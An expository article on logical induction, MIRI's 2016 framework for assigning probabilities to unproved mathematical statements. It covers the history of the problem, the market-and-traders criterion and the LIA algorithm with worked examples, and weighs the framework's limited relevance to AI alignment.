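# Logical induction: a mathematical success and its limited use in AI alignment

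## The problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, published it in 2016. Their paper contains a criterion for how a reasoner's probabilities should behave over time, an algorithm that meets it, and proofs that many features of good reasoning follow from the criterion. Mathematicians and AI safety researchers admired the result, but it has had little visible effect on machine learning or practical safety work. Philosophers and statisticians had worked on the underlying problem since at least 1950.

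### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduces the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly what program it runs may still be unsure of the output, either because the input depended on a coin toss she did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and she has not worked that out. She has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but she could work out the digit by thought alone, given enough time. Her doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a claim that known axioms or a known program already settle, but which the reasoner has not had time to work out.

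People routinely estimate probabilities for mathematical claims they can't yet settle. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of the digit of pi in position 10^100. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and most people would put about one in ten on each possibility, although nothing about the digit is random and no mathematician has proved that pi's digits occur equally often. Similarly, a number theorist who has not yet tried dividing a large number N by anything can reasonably say that the chance it is prime is about 1/ln N. It is harder to judge how much a new proof should change confidence in a related conjecture. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Bayes' theorem,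 the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, does not determine how much they should have raised it.

The obstacle is that probabilities must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, since B holds wherever A holds. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, arithmetic alone is enough to establish it, so A implies B, and P(B) must be at least P(A), which is 1. If B is false, the same argument gives probability 1 to "the digit is not a 7" and therefore 0 to B. The laws of probability thus require P(B) to be either 0 or 1, which rules out the sensible answer of one tenth.

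Yuan reaches the same conclusion from the axioms of probability. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if it gives probability 1 to a trivial truth, gives equal probabilities to equivalent sentences, and satisfies P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Given the axioms of a theory, all its theorems are equivalent to the trivial truth, so they all get probability 1. Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with the result that a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, which are the mathematical structures in which they hold. A coherent reasoner can therefore doubt a sentence that is true in some models and false in others, such as the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but not a digit of pi, which is the same in every model. Standard probability theory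 thus assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

Dropping all logical constraints between sentences does not help. One can define a distribution in which "φ" and "not φ" are unrelated variables, as Soares (2016) grants in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, but then the names are only labels and the distribution is no help in reasoning about logic. A useful theory has to weaken coherence while keeping much of it.

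### The bookie who knows one more theorem

The best-known defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a probability as a price. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she also thinks a dry day is 60% likely, a bookie can sell her tickets on both outcomes for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds, that together guarantee a loss. De Finetti argued that only a person whose probabilities obey the standard axioms is safe from Dutch books.

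*Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells, 1990) explains that the bookie needs no more facts about the world than his victim has, only enough logic and mathematics to spot the inconsistency and work out the bets. This is part of the argument's appeal, and it seems fair for claims about the weather, but for claims about mathematics it lets the bookie exploit a reasoner who has simply computed less than he has. Suppose she prices a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 at ten cents, and he has computed the digit. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket from her and she loses 90 cents. If it is anything else, he sells her the ticket and she loses ten cents. The digit is the same in every possible state of the world, so she loses in all of them, and the bet counts as a Dutch book. To be safe from every such bet, she would have to be logically omniscient.

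The statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi has to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking quotes this remark in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967).

### Attempts before 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good, who also proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) starts from a "body of beliefs", a set of equalities and inequalities between degrees of belief that a person judges reasonable, and uses the axioms of probability to derive their consequences. He deliberately leaves some freedom of choice to the individual. This freedom suits a statistician, but a machine needs a rule, and Good remarked that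 an electronic reasoning machine would require something like Rudolf Carnap's theory, in which the choice of language fixes the probabilities.

In 1964, Gaifman formalised a weaker requirement, that the beliefs a reasoner would reach with infinite time to think should be coherent. This permits almost any beliefs in the meantime. Garrabrant and his co-authors give the example of a program that someone will run on the input 7. A reasoner could assign 100% probability to both "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Gaifman also proposed that as a reasoner checks more and more instances of a universal claim, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty. This seemingly harmless requirement turned out to cause a serious conflict.

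Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility in the axioms with "personal possibility". A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. A person may know p and know that p implies q, yet not know q because she has never put the two together. The bookie in Hacking's revised Dutch book argument is not allowed to know more than she does. Eells objects that this makes the standard of rationality too weak. If the reasoner has not noticed an inconsistency in her beliefs, no permitted bookie knows of it either, and she still counts as rational.

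Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that scientists often support a new theory T with evidence E that was already known. The usual example is Einstein's explanation of the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured more than half a century earlier. In Bayesian terms, however, if E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(T given E) = P(T), so E cannot support T. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, attributed the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident when he discovered that his equations entailed the drift, but a logically omniscient reasoner would have seen the entailment at once.

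In a comment on Yuan's post, David Corfield gives a small numerical example. A student is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone. A friend tells her that at height zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula yields it. If she puts 10% on the formula being wrong and passing this test anyway, her confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

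To allow for such learning, Garber treats each sentence of the form "A entails B" as an atom with no internal structure, and adds the rule that given A and "A entails B", the probability of B is 1. He then proves that some probability function obeys this rule while giving practically every such sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This is an advance because it shows that doubt about entailments need not lead to contradiction, but it does not determine what the probabilities should be. Eells also objects that Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology built from the atoms, however complex, yet may doubt "for all x, if Fx then Fx". He thinks that which logical facts a rational person must recognize should depend on how complex those facts are, but he left it to others to construct a measure of that complexity.

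Work on explicit constructions resumed in the 2010s. Abram Demski proposed one in 2012. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a later post on a variant of it, describes the basic method, which draws sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence some chance, discards any that contradict the sentences already drawn, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting list. According to Soares, Demski's prior cannot reason about ordinary arithmetic. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, the prior treats them as independent, and the probability that they all hold is zero. The prior therefore cannot be used to work out what follows from them, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined.

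Marcus Hutter and colleagues, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), looked for a prior that makes it possible to learn universal laws from their instances, as Gaifman had wanted. They proved that two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient for this. The Gaifman condition ties the probability of a universal claim to that of its instances, and the Cournot condition gives positive probability to every sentence that holds in a suitable kind of model. They also proved that a prior satisfying both exists whenever the language has a countable alphabet, but no computer can calculate or even approximate it.

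The reason is a result that Will Sawin and Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 and that MIRI's *New report* (2014) made public. If a computable reasoner becomes certain in the limit of every true Π1 sentence, and is coherent in a fairly weak sense, then in the limit it assigns arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. A Π1 sentence says that every number passes some finite check. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence says that for every x there is a y such that the pair passes a finite check. The twin prime conjecture is one, since it says that beyond every number there is a further pair of twin primes.

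Denying a Π2 sentence means claiming that some particular x fails for every y. If the denial is true, a single true Π1 sentence implies it, so the reasoner's confidence in the denial also goes to 1. Suppose the reasoner gave every true Π2 sentence a limiting probability of at least 1%. Its confidence in a denial would then converge to 1 if the denial were true and to at most 99% if it were false. A program could therefore separate true Π2 sentences from false ones, in the limit, by checking whether this confidence was above or below 99.5%. Computability theory rules out any such program. The same argument works for any other positive lower bound in place of 1%.

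The requirements proposed since 1950 could not all be met together, so Garrabrant and colleagues dropped Gaifman's requirement about universal claims. They kept computability, coherence in the limit, and the rule against assigning extreme probabilities without proof.

### Why a safety institute took it up

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, act in line with human interests. Agent foundations is a branch of alignment that seeks a mathematical theory of reasoning and decision-making for agents that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI's case for studying unproved mathematics as part of agent foundations is clearest in a September 2016 document, in which Nate Soares answered anonymous reviewers of three earlier MIRI papers. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, had recruited the reviewers, several of whom doubted that such work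 mattered for real systems.

Soares expected any generally intelligent system to face questions that it lacks the time to answer by deduction, above all questions about what long-running programs will do. The problem is hardest when the program is the system's own source code, which it cannot simply run to the end to see what it will decide. Soares did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic, but mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims like "this program outputs 7", so probabilities over logical sentences were the simplest setting for a toy model. Engineers use classical probability theory to design and analyse systems that are uncertain about the physical world, and Soares wanted the corresponding tool for systems that are uncertain about the consequences of what they know.

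He also tied the problem to decision-making. In one example, a function takes an AI system's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the system takes it. Choosing well means finding an action that makes the output large, but nobody can compute such a function outright, so the choice has to rest on logically uncertain estimates. In another, two copies of one deterministic program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ideally, each copy would reason that if it cooperates, the other will too. But the program has only one possible output, so one of the two cases it is comparing is logically impossible, and it needs a way to assign probabilities to both.

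MIRI did not expect this work to yield software soon. Soares describes its approach as imagining how to design an aligned system in theory, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles that nobody could overcome even then. When a reviewer complained about exponential running times, Soares replied that the existing ideals of induction were not computable at all, so a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress.

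The step from logical uncertainty to safety is the weakest part of the case. It assumes that people cannot reliably align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research can change what kind of system is developed first. Soares said these were the two points on which he and the funder's advisers probably differed, and promised to argue for them elsewhere. He admitted that choosing which gaps in the theory to work on depended on mathematical intuition, which is hard to pass on. A reader can accept everything he says about logical uncertainty as a gap in the theory of reasoning and still doubt that filling it makes any actual system safer.

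MIRI had one simple method for respecting logical relations, such as giving mutually exclusive claims probabilities that sum to at most 1, and another for picking up statistical regularities, such as the even spread of pi's digits, but could not combine them. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to achieve both at once. His solution keeps the Dutch book but limits the bookie to betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out, which is close to the complexity-based line that Eells had asked for. The paper on logical induction, by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, appeared in September 2016.

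## The criterion: beliefs as prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The logical induction criterion limits the bookie to fast betting strategies and allows the reasoner to lose some money to him. It requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to the deductive process. Each of these terms has an exact definition, and the definition of exploitation is the most important.

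### Theorems, worlds and prices

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, in which each set contains the one before. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database, with D_n as its contents on day n. In their standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems that can be proved in Peano arithmetic in at most n characters. Any program that outputs a growing list of sentences meets the definition, but the interesting cases are those where the full list determines a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

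A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence of the language. Because an arbitrary assignment can make a sentence and its negation both true, the framework uses only propositionally consistent worlds, in which the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" determine the truth value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. These rules treat an equation like "1 + 1 = 2", or a sentence beginning "there is an x such that", as a single part with no inner structure. The *plausible* worlds on day n are the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in D_n is true.

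If D_1 does not contain "1 + 1 = 2", then 1 + 1 = 2 is false in some of the worlds that are plausible on day 1. The definition deliberately allows this, because no program can decide in general whether a world is consistent with all of Peano arithmetic, but a program can check a finite list of truth values against a finite list of theorems by trying every combination. The plausible worlds are those that someone could not rule out using only the database and truth tables. As the database grows, it rules out more worlds, and in the limit only those consistent with the whole theory remain.

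A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3, ..., where P_n gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares of φ for 75 cents on day n, and the reasoner behind the market counts as 75% confident in φ. The prices on a given day need not obey the laws of probability.

Garrabrant and his co-authors imagine the reasoner recording its beliefs in a large spreadsheet, one column each day. The beliefs have to be explicit because the framework separates what a reasoner already thinks from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but if the row of ones is long enough, they have to count.

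### Traders and what they hold

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and returns an order, which lists how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell and the resulting change in cash. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, buying 3 shares of φ and selling 2 shares of ψ costs $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60, so the order is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. A trader may sell shares it does not own, but then it owes a dollar per share if the sentence is true.

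A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time bounded by a polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that takes prices as inputs, and the time limit applies only to writing the formula. The market computes the prices, which may take far longer, and must accept every order at the listed price. Traders deal only with the market and do not compete with one another.

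Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that knows some arithmetic and distrusts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. It buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It spends a net $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. The value of these holdings depends on the world, since a share is worth $1 where its sentence is true and nothing where it is false.

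| In this world, 1 + 1 = 2 is | and Goldbach's conjecture is | Value of the trader's position |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | −2.47 + 4 − 1 = +$0.53 |
| true | false | −2.47 + 4 = +$1.53 |
| false | true | −2.47 − 3 − 1 = −$6.47 |
| false | false | −2.47 − 3 = −$5.47 |

Until the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2", all four cases are plausible, and the trader may be down as much as $6.47. Once it does, the two cases in which the sentence is false are no longer plausible. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, although nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture.

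### When a trader exploits the market

To judge a trader, add up its orders from day 1 to day n and value the total in every world that is plausible on day n. Doing this for every n gives a set of numbers:

{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a plausible world on day n }

Here T_i is the trader's order on day i, and W(…) is the value of the holdings in world W. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and any such market is a *logical inductor*. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues stated the condition as requiring that, for every polynomial-time trader, if its lowest plausible worth is finite, then so is its highest.

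A simple exploitable market prices both φ and "not φ" at $0.30 every day. A trader buys one share of each for $0.60. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any propositionally consistent world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.40, even before anything has been proved. If the trader repeats the purchase daily, it is ahead by $0.40n after n days in every plausible world, so its net worth never drops below zero and has no upper limit.

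Other mistakes cost the market money only after a delay. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and in some plausible worlds it has lost all of it. From day 10 onward, every share it holds is worth $1 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day. Since it never had more than $4.50 at risk, it exploits the market.

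A trader can also profit from a price that never settles. Suppose the price of φ swings forever between 0.40 and 0.60. A trader that repeatedly buys one share at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 gains 20 cents a cycle. The most it can lose is 40 cents, if the share it holds during the first cycle turns out to be worthless. After k cycles it has 0.20k in cash, whether or not φ is true. The market is therefore exploitable even if nobody ever proves or refutes φ.

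The same strategy fails if the trader keeps buying more shares each cycle. Suppose it buys 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. The first cycle earns $2. In the second, it spends $40 and may be $38 down until it sells, which leaves it $22 ahead. In the third, it spends $400 and may be $378 down. Every cycle makes a profit, but if φ remains undecided, the possible losses grow without limit, so this trader does not exploit the market. To prove that a logical inductor's prices converge, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that never holds more than one share.

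The lower bound also rules out the gambler's trick of doubling the stake after every loss. Suppose the market prices each of a series of sentences at 0.50, such as claims that various remote digits of pi are odd. The trader stakes $1 on the first, waits for the deductive process to settle it, and moves on to the next, doubling its stake after a loss and returning to $1 after a win. A win always leaves it $1 ahead for the run, since after losing $1, $2 and $4 it wins $8. But ten losses in a row cost $1,023, and twenty cost over a million dollars. If the digits behave like coin tosses, ever longer losing runs will occur, and no fixed sum added to the trader's earlier winnings will cover them all, so its possible losses are unbounded and it does not count as exploiting the market. If instead no more than ten of these digits in a row were ever even, its losses would stay bounded and it would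 exploit the market, which is the right result because a constant price of 0.50 would not reflect that pattern.

The criterion values a trader's holdings in possible worlds because some shares never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The prices are too low, and a trader can repeatedly profit from them on paper, although no proof will ever trigger a payment on either sentence.

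The upper bound has to fail only in some plausible worlds, which makes it easier for a trader to exploit the market. Suppose the price of φ approaches zero even though the deductive process never refutes φ. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, while its number of shares grows without limit. There is always a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the market. The price of φ in a logical inductor therefore cannot approach zero unless the deductive process refutes φ.

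### Why strategies must be continuous

Trading strategies also have to be continuous functions of the prices, so a small enough change in a price changes the order only slightly. Without this rule, no market could satisfy the criterion for a theory like Peano arithmetic, which can describe computations, including the one that produces the market's own prices. A method due to Kurt Gödel can be used to write a sentence χ equivalent to "my price today is below 0.5". If the market prices χ at 0.49, χ is true and a share is worth $1, but at 0.50, χ is false and a share is worth nothing.

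A trader could buy one share of χ if the price is below 0.5 and sell one share otherwise. It would gain 51 cents at a price of 0.49, 50 cents at 0.50, and more than 50 cents at every other price. Each day has its own sentence like χ, so the trader can bet, wait until the deductive process confirms whether the price was below 0.5, and then bet on a new sentence. It never risks more than 50 cents at a time, and its profits are unlimited whatever prices the market sets.

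This trader can exploit the market only because its order jumps from buying to selling at 0.5. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must have a price in between at which it does neither. Suppose it buys a full share at 0.49 or below, sells a full share at 0.51 or above, and orders (0.5 − p)/0.01 shares at any price p between them. At exactly 0.5 it orders nothing. At 0.4999 it buys a hundredth of a share and gains about half a cent. The market can keep its total losses to this trader arbitrarily small by setting the price close enough to 0.5 each day. When many traders bet on many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

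Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. In their human parallel, a woman's friend owns a very precise brain scanner and asks her how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident that the claim is true, her probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false, but if she becomes confident that it is false, it becomes true. Her probability ends up so close to 80% that she cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it. A logical inductor responds to such sentences in the same way.

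The continuity rule barely restricts ordinary traders, because they can replace a jump with a steep slope. The trader that profits from the swings between 0.40 and 0.60 can start buying when the price drops below 0.45 and reach a full share at 0.40, then start selling above 0.55 and hold nothing by 0.60.

### How much weaker this is than the Dutch book condition

In de Finetti's argument, a reasoner fails if any set of bets guarantees a loss, however small the loss and however much computation it takes to find the bets. The criterion relaxes both conditions. A trader can make the bookie's bet on the 87,653rd digit of pi within the time limit, because a programmer can write the digit into its code. But the gain is finite, and the market can still be a logical inductor if it eventually corrects the price. The same is true for a trader with a million digits in its code.

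To exploit the market, a trader needs a fast method that keeps finding mispriced sentences forever. Known algorithms compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so if a market kept charging ten cents on day n for "the nth digit of pi is a 7", a trader could compute the digits and exploit it. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the digit in position 2^n. If no efficient method can predict these digits better than chance, a market can keep charging ten cents on day n for "the digit of pi in position 2^n is a 7".

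*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as a weakening of the classical condition in this sense. The criterion also avoids Eells's objection to Hacking's version, because a trader may know many things that the reasoner does not. If the sum of the prices of φ and "not φ" does not converge to 1, a trader will exploit them whether or not the reasoner has noticed.

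This leniency means that the criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. A market could charge 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" for a million days, lose half a million dollars to a trader that buys one share a day, then correct itself and still be a logical inductor. No finite stretch of prices can satisfy or violate the criterion, because it is a condition on the whole infinite sequence. Someone who observes a reasoner for a limited time therefore cannot tell from its probabilities alone whether it is a logical inductor.

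### Traders without opinions

Statisticians and computer scientists often make predictions by combining the advice of many experts. Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, published in 1964, is the ideal case. It combines every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, starting with more weight on simple ones and shifting weight towards those that predict well. In practice, ensemble methods in machine learning do something similar with a modest number of models. All of these schemes require each expert to make its own predictions and reward it for accuracy.

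A trader only has to find something wrong with the current prices. The trader that buys φ and "not φ" at 30 cents each needs no information about whether φ is true or what it means. Garrabrant and colleagues describe another trader that compares φ with "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ". If φ is more expensive, it does the reverse. For example, if φ is priced at 50 cents and "not not φ" at 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 6 cents. The shares cancel out in every consistent world, so the trader keeps one cent. The strategy is continuous because the size of the order varies smoothly with the price gap.

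A predicting expert would find it hard to contribute knowledge of this kind. Suppose it knows only that a certain program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the input 7. It still has to state a probability for each output, and it loses influence if it guesses badly. A trader with the same knowledge can stay out of the market until the prices of the two sentences add up to more than $1. If each sentence costs 70 cents, the trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.40. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which both sentences are true, the trader owes at most $1 and is at least 40 cents ahead.

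A forecaster can also be a trader, buying whatever is priced below its own forecast. But the prices can come to respect a complicated set of logical relations even if each trader tracks only one. Garrabrant and his co-authors speculate that this is part of why the framework works.

### Which parts of the definition could change

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the polynomial time limit is not crucial to the definition, and in the longer paper they explain that they chose it because combining polynomial-time functions gives another polynomial-time function. A stricter limit, such as linear time or time proportional to n², gives a weaker criterion that markets can satisfy with less computation. Every linear-time trader is also a polynomial-time trader, so linear-time traders cannot exploit an ordinary logical inductor. But if a market is safe only from linear-time traders, its prices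 may still fail to reflect patterns that take longer to detect.

A tighter limit would also affect the proofs, because each one describes a trader that must run within the limit. The published proof that the price of an unrefuted sentence cannot go to zero uses a trader whose strategy for day n takes on the order of n³ log n steps to write out. A quadratic limit would exclude that trader, leaving the theorem without a proof unless someone found another trader that met the limit.

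Garrabrant and colleagues let traders use formulas built from prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by anything smaller than 1. They call the exact list somewhat arbitrary, but the formulas have to be continuous, quick to write down, and varied enough to detect many kinds of mispricing.

The definition also leaves the choice of language open, requiring only that sentences combine through "and", "or" and "not". One could replace Peano arithmetic with set theory, or add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on for the bits of a stream of observations, so that the market prices claims about the physical world as well as mathematical ones. A language too weak to describe computations cannot express a sentence like χ, so Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems about what a market learns about programs and its own prices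 no longer apply. They also prove that a logical inductor's prices converge and become coherent in the limit, and these results still hold.

The deductive process determines which pricing mistakes a trader can exploit. Suppose the process never lists anything. There would always be a plausible world in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false, so a trader that bought a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents would face possible losses without limit. The market could keep that price forever and still satisfy the criterion. But it could not keep charging 30 cents each for φ and "not φ", because the rules for "not" hold in every plausible world from the start. The market's arithmetic therefore has to come from the deductive process, and the criterion is always relative to a particular one.

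## The algorithm and what it costs to run

A logical inductor must not be exploitable by any efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many such traders. LIA, the algorithm in Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 paper, merges them into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader gains almost nothing. It has three subroutines. TradingFirm builds the large trader, Budgeter limits each smaller trader's losses, and MarketMaker sets the prices.

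LIA's only outside input is a deductive process. On day n, LIA takes the theorems this process has listed so far and its own prices from days 1 to n − 1, and it outputs a finite list of prices for day n. Any sentence the large trader does not trade that day gets a default price of zero.

### Collecting the traders

No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so LIA cannot take a list of all programs and keep the fast ones. Instead, it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program on the input n and stops it after the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program has written out a valid trading strategy for that day, LIA uses it. Otherwise, the trader orders nothing that day. Every pair therefore yields an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears on the list with a polynomial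 that gives it enough time. Most of the programs produce nothing useful, and the same trader appears repeatedly with different polynomials, but neither causes a problem.

Trader k on this list joins the market on day k, so LIA handles only n traders on day n. Trader k misses its first k − 1 orders, but those could only have gained or lost a fixed amount. If it could exploit the market from day 1, it can still exploit it from day k.

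Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose. Without this limit, one trader's losses could exceed another's gains when their orders are added together, and the combined trader would then fail to exploit a market that the second trader exploits. Given a budget of b dollars, Budgeter computes the trader's net worth on every earlier day, in every world that was plausible on that day. If the net worth ever reached −b or lower, Budgeter cancels all further orders. If it did not, but today's order could take it below −b, Budgeter scales the order down until the worst-case net worth is exactly −b.

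Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is down $3 in some plausible world and places an order that would lose another $4 there. It has $2 left in that world, so Budgeter halves the order. The full order would have brought the loss to $7, which exceeds the budget, so Budgeter blocks all of the trader's orders from the next day onward.

Budgeter never interferes with a trader whose possible losses stay smaller than b. Exploitation requires bounded losses, so for any trader that exploits the market, some whole-dollar budget is large enough to leave its orders unchanged. Nobody can say in advance which budget that is, so TradingFirm includes a copy of every trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, another with $3, and so on. It adds up all the copies with weights that shrink along both lists:

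firm's order = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k under budget b)

For example, trader 3 with a budget of $2 has a weight of 2^(−5), so if it orders 32 shares, TradingFirm orders one share on its behalf. The sum covers infinitely many budgets, but LIA can compute an upper bound on what the n traders could have lost so far. A trader's order is the same for every budget above this bound, so TradingFirm combines those terms into one.

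The weights also keep the firm's losses small. A copy of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets.

### A toy day with two traders

On day 2, only traders 1 and 2 take part. Suppose both trade a single sentence φ and neither is close to using up any of its budgets. The copies of trader 1 have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 1/2, and the copies of trader 2 have weights that sum to 1/4. At a price of p dollars, trader 1 orders 2(0.8 − p) shares and trader 2 orders 4(0.5 − p), where a negative number means a sale. The firm's order is then

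1/2 × 2(0.8 − p) + 1/4 × 4(0.5 − p) = 1.3 − 2p

which is zero at p = 0.65. At this price, trader 1 buys 0.3 shares and trader 2 sells 0.6. After weighting, each accounts for 0.15 shares, and the two orders cancel. The firm gains nothing whether φ is true or false. In their slides, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the general case in the same way: the prices make the traders trade mostly with each other, so they get little of the market's money.

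The price of 65 cents is a weighted compromise between the two traders. It moves towards the truth because traders who are wrong run out of money. Suppose the deductive process has already listed φ, both traders repeat their strategies every day, no other trader places orders, and MarketMaker always finds the exact price. Trader 2 sells 0.6 shares at 65 cents and owes a dollar on each, so it loses 21 cents a day. On the fifth such day, its $1 copy reaches its limit and then drops out, which halves trader 2's total weight to 1/8 and raises the price to 70 cents. When the $2 copy drops out, the price rises to 74 cents, and as more copies follow, it approaches the 80 cents at which trader 1 stops buying. Raising it further takes a trader that buys φ at any price below a dollar, and the full list contains such traders.

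In LIA, theorems affect prices only through these budgets. MarketMaker checks prices against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the traded sentences, including those in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false or φ and "not φ" are both true. Only Budgeter uses the deductive process and the rules of logic, to work out which losses are still plausible. The prices of φ and "not φ" come to add up to a dollar because traders who exploit any discrepancy keep their money and those who bet the other way lose theirs, not because the algorithm has a rule requiring it. Garrabrant and colleagues draw this lesson later in the same slides, suggesting that a powerful procedure for balancing bets can and must learn to mimic the deductive rules that settle them.

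### How MarketMaker finds the prices

Solving for the price is easy with one sentence and two simple traders. It is harder with many sentences, because a trader's order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, and a price change that stops the firm from buying φ may cause it to start buying ψ.

To prove that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would order at the current prices, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. They admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the rule raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. The possible price lists for m sentences form an m-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube into itself. The rule is continuous because trading strategies have to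 be continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one price list unchanged.

At such a fixed point, if the firm is buying a sentence, the sentence's price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. If the firm is selling, the price must already be zero. At any price in between, the firm orders nothing. Nobody can profit by buying a share for $1 or selling one for nothing, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

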